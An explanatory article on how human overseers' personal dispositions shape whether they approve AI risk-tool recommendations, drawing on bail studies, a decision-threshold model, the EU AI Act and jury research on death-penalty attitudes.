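# How Overseers' Personal Dispositions Shape Which AI Recommendations Get Approved

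## Overseers, raters and what counts as a disposition

Courts, employers, banks and online platforms use AI systems that make recommendations, which a person then approves, changes or rejects. Two people may respond differently to the same recommendation, partly because of how harsh they tend to be, where they stand politically, what they already believe about the matter and how well they understand the software. Lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied these personal differences, mostly in separate literatures.

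After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and in some courts the file includes a risk score. *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) describes one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of jurisdictions have adopted. It uses the defendant's age group and eight facts about criminal history and conduct to estimate the chances that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Suppose a 30-year-old man with two old convictions and one missed court date is charged with shoplifting, and the tool recommends release. One judge releases him. Another judge, with the same file and the same recommendation, sets bail he cannot pay, and he stays in jail.

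This example is constructed, since courts seldom give the same live case to two judges separately. But judges in real courts also vary widely in how often they follow recommendations. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, looked at cases where the tool recommended release. Fifteen percent of judges followed that recommendation less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time. Those judges had different defendants before them, so the rates alone cannot show how much of the variation comes from the judges and how much from their caseloads.

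Other researchers have compared decisions on the same case, though without AI advice. In a Polish exam for early-career judges, 232 candidates sentenced an offender using the same court file of over 100 pages. According to the University of Cambridge, 54 percent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent immediate prison and 5 percent a fine. Working judges also disagree on identical facts. The economist Henrik Sigstad used such disagreements in a study of more than 2,900 cases where several judges voted on the same defendant, as summarised by BI Norwegian Business School (2026).

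### The overseer and the rater

Both judges in the shoplifting case are overseers, meaning people who approve, change or reject individual AI recommendations before they take effect. Many writers use "human oversight" more broadly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, which includes the work of people who never review individual cases. Under that definition, a system designer who watches for a slow decline in a model's accuracy and then retrains it is doing oversight, and so is a compliance officer who orders the retraining. The narrower meaning used here fits what the paper calls real-time oversight, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient.

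A rater also judges AI outputs, but developers use the rater's judgments to train or evaluate a model. Raters are often paid annotators who work through contractors or crowdwork platforms. A typical task shows the rater two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. If the choice has an effect, it comes later and reaches everyone who uses the model, rather than immediately deciding something like one person's bail.

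Raters' preferences usually reach a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes three stages. First, developers take a language model already trained on large amounts of text and train it further on prompts paired with the kind of responses they want. Second, raters compare outputs, and developers fit a separate reward model to the raters' choices. The reward model gives any answer a single score representing how much raters would like it. Third, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it close to the model from the first stage.

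During optimization, the scores come from the reward model rather than people, so a rater who left the project months ago can still have some influence on the result. Averaging a large number of labels cancels raters' random errors but not a leaning that most of them share. Developers commonly treat all disagreement among raters as noise around one true preference and rely on averaging to remove it.

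Direct preference optimization (DPO) also relies on raters' choices between pairs of answers, but it trains the language model on those choices directly, without a separate reward model.

The same person can be both an overseer and a rater. A bank might log when its loan officers approve the AI's recommendations and when they override them, which means making any decision that departs from the recommendation. If the bank later trains a new model on that log, the officers have become raters, perhaps without knowing it.

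### Telling a disposition from a mood, a group or a skill

A disposition is a person's fairly stable tendency to judge in one direction across many cases. One harsh ruling is weak evidence of it. The Polish exam shows how widely people's sentences can differ on the same file, but each candidate sentenced only one offender, so the results don't show whether those who chose prison would choose it again for the next offender.

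Researchers need many rulings from each person to identify a disposition. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared similar cases among 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Outcomes agreed 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate had decided both cases, but only about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates had. If rulings depended only on passing moods, magistrates would agree with their own earlier decisions no more often than with a colleague's. The gap of about 20 points suggests that something stable about each magistrate affects the rulings.

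The other 24 percent, where magistrates departed from their own practice, is harder to interpret. Moods may not explain all of it, because "similar" here means similar in the court's database. Manchanda and colleagues also identified decisions that no simple rule for that magistrate could explain and read the hearing records for a sample of them. They traced every one to a data-entry or form error, to charges outside the county, or to some detail of the case that the database lacked. At least some of the apparent inconsistency in court data is therefore due to missing information.

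A passing state, such as fatigue or distress, can push judgments in one direction just as a disposition can, but it ends when its cause does. A night's sleep may change a tired judge's rulings but won't make a punitive judge less punitive. States and dispositions can be harder to distinguish in raters, because the strain may last as long as the job. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose the untested hypothesis that sustained distress shifts which answers raters prefer. In a few months of ratings, such a shift could look like a trait, and only a change in working conditions would show which it was.

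Group membership is distinct from disposition. Anwar and colleagues found that a judge's age, previous occupation and the area the judge represents helped to predict how often the judge followed the tool's recommendation. Yet half of the variation between judges had no link to anything the researchers observed about them. Some of that half may be disposition, and some will be other things they could not measure. Two former prosecutors of the same age from the same district can therefore behave quite differently, and an organisation that picks overseers by group is using a rough proxy for how they will behave.

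Skill is harder to separate from disposition because the two are mixed in practice. Suppose two judges would rank 100 defendants from safest to riskiest in the same order, but the first releases the safest 80 and the second only the safest 50. They are equally good at judging risk but differ in how much they will accept, and the cut-off each one uses is called a decision threshold. A third judge also releases 80 defendants but chooses them badly, so more of them fail to return to court. This judge is as lenient as the first but less skilled.

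A high override rate is therefore weak evidence by itself. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, covers a 2025 study in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. An override by one of those judges may well be a correction. To look for the reason they did better, the researchers collected details from the case reports, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's own recommendation.

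Some stable tendencies belong to the office more than to the person who holds it. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed 27 judges in four large American counties, two of which have judges who stand for re-election. Many said that public scrutiny made them worry about releasing someone who then does harm. Judges who jail someone harmless seemed to face no comparable scrutiny. Because this pressure constantly pushes judges toward detention, it would look much like a punitive disposition in court records, but a successor in the same seat would feel it too.

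A disposition can also be limited to one kind of case, rather than a general lean towards harshness or mercy, because the "many cases" in the definition can all be of that kind. One judge in Esthappan's interviews, under the pseudonym Garcia, routinely dismissed scores that she thought too high, such as that of a 62-year-old charged over a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. She also ordered detention for a defendant with a low score because the charge involved an extended magazine, which lets a gun hold more rounds than normal. She might look moderate overall, but her view of such weapons is firm and predictable. Similarly, two of the magistrates in the Harris County data disagreed in 94 percent of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger.

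### Punitiveness, ideology and technical literacy

Punitiveness is a disposition to favour conviction, detention or harsher punishment on the same facts. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "courts are too soft on offenders", or by observing behaviour. They may give many people the same written case and compare the sentences they choose, or compare a judge's detention rate with the rates of colleagues who are randomly assigned cases from the same pool. Questionnaire answers may not match how judges decide real cases. Detention rates reflect real decisions, but they also depend on the judge's skill and the pressures of the job.

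Ideology means a person's fairly settled political outlook. In most studies, people place themselves on a left-right scale, or state their party or their views on particular issues. Judges rarely answer such questions, so researchers often use the party of the president or governor who appointed them. This measure is crude because it assigns the same ideology to every appointee of one governor.

Technical literacy fits awkwardly among dispositions, since knowing how a risk score works is closer to a skill than a tendency. It is included because it may shift a person's reliance, the weight they give the AI's advice against their own view, in a consistent direction. Researchers either ask people to rate their own knowledge or test them on it, and the results can differ because some people are confident but wrong. Literacy varies even among professionals who use the same tool. *Ghosting the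 Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a risk assessment tool, cites earlier work in Virginia which found that judges differed greatly in their attitudes to risk assessment, their literacy about it and how far they followed its recommendations. This finding does not show that the differences in literacy caused the other two.

### Human oversight as a legal safeguard

These differences matter because lawmakers rely on overseers to catch what technical safeguards miss. But human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases, as Gaube and colleagues point out.

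The central rule in the European Union is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, a legal class that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and the courts. The companies that develop these systems, called providers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stop it. They must also be free to disregard or override the output in any particular situation.

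Article 14 contains no standard for when an overseer should use that freedom. The only human tendency it names is automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine's output. It does not mention overseers who override too readily, or who approve harsh recommendations and reject lenient ones. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to support overseers and to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but both judges in the shoplifting case could have those qualifications.

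Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act do not apply yet. Most obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed that date. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. Under the amending regulation, the two articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and the administration of justice. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

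The obligations apply to systems already in use by those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and public bodies must make high-risk systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change. A risk tool that a European court installs in 2026 could therefore run for more than three years without being subject to Article 14.

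The same regulation rewrote the Act's AI literacy rule, which already applies to providers and deployers. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Article 14 requires more than one person's judgment only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law may waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work.

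## Three ways a disposition changes an approval

The two judges in the shoplifting case had the same file and the same recommendation, but only one approved it. The harsher judge may have accepted the tool's risk estimate but been less willing to take that risk. The judge may instead have found the file more alarming, or given the tool's estimate little weight. A simple model of a single approval decision helps separate these explanations.

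In the model, the AI estimates the probability that a defendant will do harm if released, such as by missing court or committing a new crime, and recommends release or detention. The overseer makes their own estimate from the file and the hearing, combines it with the AI's, and orders detention if the result is above a threshold. A disposition can affect the overseer's own estimate, how they combine the two estimates, or where they set the threshold.

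### The threshold

The overseer can make a false positive error, by detaining someone who would have done no harm, or a false negative error, by releasing someone who then does harm. The penalties for these errors are c_FP and c_FN respectively, and correct decisions have no penalty.

Let p be the probability of harm. Detention is a mistake only if the defendant is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Release is a mistake only if the defendant does harm, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. An overseer who wants the lower expected cost, and who detains if the two are equal, will detain when

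(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN.

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN). Dividing by the sum of the two costs then gives the rule: detain if p ≥ t, where

t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

This t is the decision threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive the same threshold for a judge choosing between jail and release. Only the ratio of the losses from the two errors matters, since doubling both leaves t unchanged. The rule also fits a lender deciding whether to refuse a loan, where the errors are losing a good customer and lending to someone who defaults.

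Suppose the AI estimates the risk at 0.30 and recommends release, and two overseers both accept that estimate. One thinks a harmful release and a needless detention are equally bad, so her threshold t is 0.5 and she approves. The other thinks a harmful release is three times as bad, so his threshold is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25 and he overrides. His override is consistent with his weights, which give detention an expected loss of 0.7 and release an expected loss of 0.9.

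The recommendation also contains a threshold, because someone had to decide which scores were low enough for release. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how Kentucky set its threshold. The state's risk tool gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, and from June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14, which covered 90 percent of cases. Judges had previously granted such release in only 32 percent. A cut-off of 4 would have matched their earlier practice. A Kentucky judge could therefore have trusted every score and still often overridden the recommendation, because they disagreed with the legislature about how much risk to accept.

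An overseer's threshold can also move without any change in disposition. Many Kentucky judges already used the tool's risk levels before the law changed, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. Even so, Albright estimates that the recommendations themselves increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off. She suggests that they reduce the blame a judge expects, because the judge can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. In the model, that lowers c_FN, the weight an overseer gives to a harmful release, and raises t. If the recommendation cut the harsher overseer's c_FN by a third, his threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.33, and he would approve release at a risk of 0.30.

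McLaughlin and Spiess reach a similar result by adding a personal penalty for errors made by departing from the recommendation, as when a departure triggers an audit. Two equally punitive judges could therefore override recommendations at different rates because only one works in a court that audits departures.

### The reading of the evidence

Two overseers can agree on how bad each kind of mistake would be and still disagree about the defendant's risk. If both have a detention threshold of 0.4, and after the same hearing one estimates the risk at 0.3 and the other at 0.5, only the second will want to detain.

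Thompson, Cowan and colleagues (1984), in *Death Penalty Attitudes and Conviction Proneness*, tested for this kind of difference among Californians eligible for jury service. Participants watched a 20-minute video in which a police officer and a defendant gave conflicting accounts of a struggle. Nineteen of the viewers could have served on a death penalty jury, and 16 opposed the death penalty so strongly that the law would have excluded them. On average, the first group's answers favored the prosecution more on all 16 questions about the testimony, and ten of the differences were statistically significant. Viewers' attitudes to the death penalty, expressed weeks earlier, correlated at 0.60 with their overall reading of the evidence.

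The study had few participants, and they watched only one piece of testimony, in which a white officer accused a black man. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the difference might shrink or reverse if the officer were on trial. The participants also differed in how much they said they would regret each kind of wrong verdict. This suggests that their thresholds differed too, and that one attitude can affect a decision in more than one way.

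The difference in reading probably comes partly from whom people believe. Someone who trusts the police gives more weight to an officer's account and tends to fill gaps in the story with what they expect of officers and suspects. Attention may matter too. Ellsworth (2003), in *Some Steps Between Attitudes and Verdicts*, gives the example of a hunter on a jury, who may listen more closely than other jurors to testimony about a bullet's path. The example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it, and a difference in attention needn't favour either side.

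In motivated reasoning, people judge facts in a way that suits the conclusion they already want. In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) told half of their participants that a group of demonstrators opposed abortion, and the other half that it opposed the military's policy on gay service members. People with opposing cultural outlooks who had heard the same story disagreed sharply about whether the demonstrators had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. So did people with similar outlooks who had heard different stories. This second result shows that people's view of the facts depended on which cause they thought they were watching, which a general suspicion of protesters would not explain.

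An overseer in court has many details to interpret in this way. *Man and machine* gives remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of details that a judge can see but a risk tool does not record. Only some of these details help predict harm. Requiring overseers to ignore everything outside the tool's data would limit the influence of their dispositions, but it would also prevent some correct overrides.

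### Reliance on the AI

The last part of the model is the weight that the overseer gives to the AI's estimate. One convenient way to combine two probabilities is to convert each to log-odds, written logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), take a weighted average, and convert the result back:

logit(q) = (1 − w) × logit(own) + w × logit(AI).

Here q is the overseer's final estimate, and w is their reliance on the AI, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt its figure. The overseer detains if q is at least t.

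Suppose an overseer's own estimate is 0.6, the AI's is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.4. In log-odds, the two estimates are about 0.41 and −1.39. If the overseer gives the AI's estimate a weight of w = 0.3, the weighted average is −0.13, which converts to a q of about 0.47, and the overseer detains. With w = 0.8, the average is −1.03 and q is about 0.26, so the overseer releases. The decision changes at a w of about 0.45. Only w differs between the two cases, and the overseer's view of how bad each error would be stays the same.

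Because q always lies between the two estimates, reliance affects the decision only when they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In this case, an overseer who puts the risk at 0.35 would choose release for any value of w.

As reliance on the AI (w) rises, the overseer's own reading of the evidence has less influence, so an accurate AI can dilute a skewed reading. But it cannot dilute the effect of the overseer's threshold. The harsher overseer in the earlier example accepted the AI's 0.30 in full (w = 1) and still overrode the recommendation.

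A person's w may also differ from one recommendation to the next. An overseer who distrusts software in general has a low w for every case, while a punitive one might have a high w for alarming scores and a low w for reassuring ones. The second pattern is called selective adherence, where people follow advice more often when it fits their existing beliefs or preferences.

People do not follow the formula exactly. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 participants in the United States photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. An AI assistant then said "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of before-and-after estimates. Participants who were nearly certain changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted them, and hardly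 at all when it agreed.

With a fixed w, the log-odds formula instead predicts that near-certain people stay close to where they started and undecided people move further. Kovach and colleagues found that a more flexible rule from the same family fitted the average responses worse than two alternatives. The formula is still useful for showing how reliance can change a decision, but a w estimated from moderate cases may not hold for an overseer who feels sure.

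### What an override rate cannot show

An override rate combines all three routes. Suppose the AI estimates a defendant's risk at 0.20 and recommends release. The first overseer in the table approves, and each of the others differs from the first in only one respect.

| Overseer | Own estimate | Reliance (w) | Threshold (t) | Final estimate (q) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Release |
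| Lower threshold | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.33 | Detain |
| More alarmed reading | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Detain |
| Less reliance | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Detain |

The three overrides would look identical in the court's records, but their remedies differ. Training on how to read a file might help the alarmed overseer, and evidence of the tool's accuracy might help the one who relies on it too little. Neither would affect the overseer with the lower threshold, who doesn't disagree about the facts.

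The direction of an overseer's overrides helps somewhat in telling these dispositions apart. Suppose that in another case the AI estimates the risk at 0.60 and recommends detention, while an ordinary reading of the file suggests 0.30. The overseer with low reliance on the AI arrives at about 0.36 and releases the defendant, while the other three detain. Someone who relies little on the AI will therefore tend to override in both directions, whereas someone with a low threshold or an alarmed reading of the file will tend to override towards detention.

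Those last two are much harder to tell apart. If the alarmed overseer inflates the odds of harm by the same proportion in every case, the effect is almost exactly the same as lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30. The two would agree on virtually every defendant, so collecting more of their decisions would not help distinguish them. Economists face the same difficulty. *Revealed Information* (2024) uses bail as an example to examine which combinations of a judge's preferences and prior beliefs could have produced the recorded decisions. In general, more than one combination can fit.

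Researchers can learn more by asking overseers for probabilities as well as decisions. An estimate made before the AI's advice shows how the person read the evidence, and a second made afterwards shows how far the advice moved them. Researchers can then infer the person's threshold from the final estimates at which the person starts to detain. Asking people directly for their threshold is less reliable. Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025), in *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, note that people who vote to convict tend to name a lower standard of proof than people who vote to acquit, and may be adjusting the standard to match their verdict.

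Some overrides don't come from any of the three routes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers see a risk score when they decide whether a call needs investigation. The workers must also consider matters outside the score, such as resources and recent investigations, so they can trust it and still depart from it. A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores, and workers followed those less often than correct ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Trying to reduce overrides there would have discouraged some good decisions.

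### Whether a different threshold is a bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue in *Man and machine* that ideological differences in severity are not necessarily bias in the sense of a departure from rationality. Jailing more defendants tends to prevent some crime, but it also jails more people who would have committed none. A conservative judge may accept more of these unnecessary detentions to prevent crime, and a progressive judge may accept more crime to avoid them. On this view, the overseers with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 disagree about values, and no further fact about the defendant would show that either is wrong.

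The reply is that like cases should be treated alike. A defendant with a risk of 0.30 goes home or to jail depending on which of the two overseers is on duty, and he can neither choose the overseer nor know the threshold. The court as a whole is inconsistent, even though each overseer may be consistent. Hartsough and colleagues make a related point about trials, where they say courts need to apply standards of proof fairly and consistently because the decisions have such serious consequences for the parties and society.

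If c_FP and c_FN are the overseer's own costs, we should expect overseers to have different thresholds. For criminal trials, *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2018) instead proposes the standard of proof that minimises the expected total cost to society of false convictions and false acquittals. It treats the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted as a judge's estimate of those social costs, and such an estimate can be wrong. If bail works the same way, two judges who use very different thresholds for the same defendant cannot both be right.

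The like-cases reply is stronger where an institution has already chosen the trade-off. Kentucky's legislature at least recommended one, and a judge who regularly substituted a personal threshold would need a reason beyond preferring it. Where the law states only its aims, such as court appearance and public safety, someone still has to decide how much detention a given reduction in risk is worth. A common threshold would make the court consistent, but it could be consistently too harsh or too lenient. Treating like cases alike also wouldn't require the same t for every defendant, because a needless week in jail does more harm to someone who will lose a job over it.

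The defence based on values also covers only differences that come from the threshold. An overseer who overestimates the risk because of whom he is inclined to believe has made an error by his own standards, even if the result looks like principled severity. *Man and machine* describes a study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) in which stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk predicted by an algorithm. If those judges had differed only in having lower thresholds, the additional people should have been the next riskiest, though the judges may have known things that the algorithm did not.

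## What jury research says about attitudes and verdicts

A jury trial puts the same evidence before a group of people, whereas a bail hearing puts it before one judge. In *Jury Decision Making*, Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) found 206 studies of deliberating juries, real or simulated, from between 1955 and 1999. Other researchers leave out deliberation. They typically measure people's attitudes, show everyone the same trial and ask each person for a verdict.

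### Ellsworth's paradox

Most attempts to predict verdicts from jurors' personalities, attitudes or backgrounds have done badly. Some commentators concluded that the evidence decides the verdict and that differences between jurors hardly matter. Ellsworth objects that in most trials jurors disagree on the first vote. They have all heard the same testimony, so the disagreement must come from the jurors.

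Disagreement among jurors need not come from their dispositions. A juror who slept badly may miss part of the afternoon's testimony. Another may read a relevant newspaper article between trial days, or notice that the victim looks just like the juror's own deceitful uncle. Such accidents can split a jury even if stable traits explain little of the disagreement.

Unlike the Harris County bail records, jury studies rarely include many decisions by the same person, as Ellsworth notes. So researchers usually have to test whether a person's questionnaire answers predict a single verdict.

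Early researchers looked for "hardliners" and "bleeding hearts" who would lean the same way in almost any criminal trial, and mostly failed to find them. Researchers now tend to expect a person to lean one way only in certain kinds of cases. Attitudes to the death penalty are an exception, because they predict verdicts across a wide range of crimes.

### Support for the death penalty and votes to convict

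In American death penalty trials, courts exclude people from the jury if they say they would never vote for a death sentence, whatever the evidence. Defendants argued that the remaining jurors, called death-qualified, were more likely to convict. If so, the exclusion would put defendants at a disadvantage when the jury decides guilt, before it considers punishment.

Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth (1984), in *The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict*, tested the claim with 288 Californian adults, 258 death-qualified and 30 excludable. The researchers had turned away anyone who said they could not judge guilt fairly in a capital case. Participants watched a two-and-a-half-hour re-enactment of the real homicide trial of a man who had stabbed another outside a bar. The defendant said that the victim had come at him with a razor and run onto the knife. Participants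 could choose first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter or not guilty.

Before any discussion, 77.9 percent of the death-qualified jurors and 53.3 percent of the excludable jurors voted to convict on some charge. After an hour of deliberation, the figures were 86.3 and 65.5 percent, so the gap narrowed only from 25 points to 21.

Most participants had answered a newspaper advertisement, and the excludable group was small, so the exact gap is uncertain. The direction is much less uncertain, because Cowan and colleagues reviewed earlier studies that used other methods and found the same pattern. Goldberg (1970) gave 200 college students in Georgia 16 short written cases. Goldberg used an older legal test, which asked whether people had "conscientious scruples" against the death penalty and so counted more people as opponents. Jurow (1971) played recordings of two simulated murder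 trials to 211 employees of one company. The table gives the share of guilty votes in the studies that reported rates.

| Study | Death-qualified, or without scruples | Excludable, or with scruples | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, 16 written cases | 75% | 69% | 6 |
| Jurow, robbery and murder | 44.7% | 33.3% | 11 |
| Jurow, rape and murder | 60% | 42.9% | 17 |
| Cowan and colleagues, first vote | 77.9% | 53.3% | 25 |

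Goldberg's gap narrowly missed statistical significance, and Jurow had too few excludable participants to test that comparison reliably. But two larger studies in the same review found a gap in the same direction. In a 1971 Harris poll, 2,068 adults read four short cases, and those who could never vote for the death penalty convicted less often in all four.

Zeisel (1968) studied real trials by asking jurors in Chicago and New York how they and their fellow jurors had voted on the first ballot, which gave him 464 votes. To allow for the strength of the evidence, he compared jurors whose juries had split the same way, such as eight to four for guilty. In 10 of the 11 possible splits, jurors without scruples about the death penalty had voted guilty more often. Zeisel relied on jurors' memories, but his result makes it harder to dismiss the pattern as a product of artificial trials.

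The pattern has exceptions. Ellsworth mentions some evidence that death penalty supporters are more likely than opponents to acquit in drink-driving cases. Perhaps a person driving home from a bar doesn't fit their idea of a criminal. Whatever the reason, a judge's record in violent cases may be a poor guide to how the same judge treats drunk drivers.

### What an r² of 0.04 means in conviction rates

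Ellsworth estimates that death penalty attitudes typically account statistically for about 4% of the variation in verdicts (r² ≈ 0.04, where r is the correlation between attitude and verdict). An r² this small can still correspond to a large difference in conviction rates.

Suppose jurors fall into two groups, supporters and opponents, and each juror votes guilty or not guilty. The gap between the two groups' conviction rates is then

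gap = r × √(p(1 − p)) / √(g(1 − g)),

where p is the share of all jurors who vote guilty and g is the share who are supporters. An r² of 0.04 means an r of 0.2. If half of the jurors are supporters and half of all votes are guilty, the two square roots cancel and the gap is 0.2. Supporters then convict 60 percent of the time and opponents 40 percent. If three-quarters of all votes are guilty, the rates are about 84 and 66 percent.

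Under this formula, r² can be low because the groups differ little or because one of them is rare. In the trial that Cowan and colleagues used, the conviction rates differed by 25 points, but r² was only about 0.03 because just one juror in ten was excludable. With groups of equal size and the same conviction rates, r² would have been about 0.07.

A juror's attitude is still a weak guide to that juror's vote. With rates of 60 and 40 percent, someone who guessed every vote from the juror's attitude would be right 60 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a coin toss. Ellsworth compares this to using a baseball player's batting average to predict whether he will get a hit in a particular turn at bat.

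However, a batting average matters a great deal over a season, and an overseer, unlike a juror with one verdict, decides many cases. If one overseer detained people in 60% of cases and another in 40%, the first would detain 200 more people over 1,000 cases each. This assumes that the gap stays the same from case to case, which the drink-driving results give reason to doubt.

Attitudes also predicted votes better than the demographic facts an organisation could look up in a personnel file. In the study by Cowan and colleagues, support for the death penalty, measured on a five-point scale, correlated at 0.19 with the harshness of the first vote, more than anything else the researchers measured. The correlations for age, sex and education were 0.07, 0.02 and −0.04.

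### How the attitude affects the verdict

Ellsworth's group tested two reasons why supporters of the death penalty might convict more often. Supporters might interpret the evidence differently, or they might need less certainty to convict.

Thompson and colleagues used their video about the struggle between a police officer and a defendant to test how viewers interpreted the evidence. They scored each viewer's 16 answers from 1 to 6, with higher scores favouring the prosecution. Death-qualified viewers averaged a total of 69.6 out of 96, compared with 52.0 for excludable viewers.

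The two groups disagreed partly about whom to believe. Death-qualified viewers rated the officer's truthfulness at 4.55, and excludable viewers rated it at 3.44. But the gap was nearly twice as wide on whether the defendant had struck the officer (4.45 against 2.37) and whether he had been wrong to try to cross the police line (4.00 against 1.95). Death-qualified viewers were also more likely to think that the defendant had been in trouble with the police before, although neither witness had mentioned his past.

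Ellsworth concedes that trust and interpretation are hard to separate here. Someone who simply liked the officer might have given answers that favoured him on every question.

Cowan and colleagues found a similar difference in their longer trial, where jurors rated how believable each witness was from 1 to 7. Death-qualified jurors gave higher ratings to a police eyewitness (5.54 against 4.24) and the forensic pathologist (6.55 against 5.62). The groups did not differ significantly on the defence witnesses. Jurors gave these ratings after voting and deliberating, so some may have adjusted them to justify their vote. That explanation fits the earlier video less well, since it showed only a fragment of a trial and the questionnaire didn't ask for a verdict.

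Death-qualified and excludable jurors drew different conclusions from the testimony, but memory doesn't appear to explain the difference. On a 14-question test about the evidence, death-qualified jurors averaged 8.83 correct answers and excludable jurors 9.17, and neither group's mistakes favored one side.

The evidence on thresholds is weaker. When Cowan and colleagues asked how probable guilt must be to justify a conviction, the two groups' answers averaged almost the same, 86.2 and 86.4 percent. Thompson and colleagues doubted that people can turn a feeling of certainty into a number, and suspected that many would name the threshold they thought proper rather than the one they would use, so they asked instead how much people would regret each kind of mistaken verdict.

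Fifteen death-qualified and 14 excludable participants imagined serving on a homicide jury and later learning the truth. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would regret each of 16 combinations of four verdicts and four possible truths. Six combinations were errors of harshness, such as convicting an innocent person, and six were errors of leniency. The researchers subtracted each participant's total regret over lenient errors from their total regret over harsh ones. The average was 127.85 for the excludable group and 1.13 for the death-qualified group, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

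Most of that difference in this sample came from the harsh errors. Excludable participants, who opposed the death penalty, rated their regret at convicting an innocent person of first-degree murder at 90.71, compared with 68.86 for death-qualified participants. The two groups reported similar regret at acquitting a first-degree murderer (71.78 and 73.73, respectively).

If we use these regrets as c_FP and c_FN in the threshold formula, the excludable group would convict at a probability of guilt of about 0.56 and the death-qualified group at about 0.48. Both figures are far below the 86 percent that participants in the larger study named. Thompson and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation because people may not choose the threshold that would minimise their regret. They use the ratings only to argue that the death-qualified group has the lower threshold.

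All three experiments also drew on one pool of people, since Thompson and colleagues recruited their viewers from the participants in the longer trial, and the same viewers completed the regret questionnaire. Nearly half of the viewers were excludable, compared with a tenth of the original sample. This probably helps explain why the attitude correlated at 0.60 with the reading of the video but only at 0.19 with the verdict in the longer trial, because a sample with many people at one extreme tends to produce a higher correlation. The reading of the video was also measured more finely, by a total of 16 answers rather than a choice among four verdicts.

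People who support the death penalty tend to trust police and prosecutors more, worry more about crime and have less patience with legal safeguards for defendants, so that support alone probably doesn't explain their verdicts. Ellsworth argues that each of these beliefs slightly shifts a different part of a juror's judgment, and that the shifts sometimes add up to a different verdict. Because no single step feels biased, jurors are unlikely to notice the effect in themselves. If she is right, asking overseers whether they judged a case fairly will reveal little about their dispositions.

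### Questionnaires for jurors

Several questionnaires measure such beliefs more directly. The review *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes the 17-item Juror Bias Scale. Nine items measure how readily a person assumes that accused people committed the crime, and the rest concern reasonable doubt. The scale thus roughly separates a person's starting estimate from their threshold.

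Another group of questionnaires measures legal authoritarianism, a preference for controlling crime over protecting defendants' rights. People who score high agree, for example, that the law coddles criminals. The litigation consultant Gayle Herde reports in The Jury Expert that Narby, Cutler and Moran's (1993) meta-analysis of earlier studies found legal authoritarianism to be a reasonable gauge of how prone people are to convict. Herde adds that it correlates more closely with verdicts than general authoritarianism does. In the homicide trial that Cowan and colleagues used, legal authoritarianism had a correlation of 0.16 with harsher first votes, slightly lower than that of death penalty attitudes.

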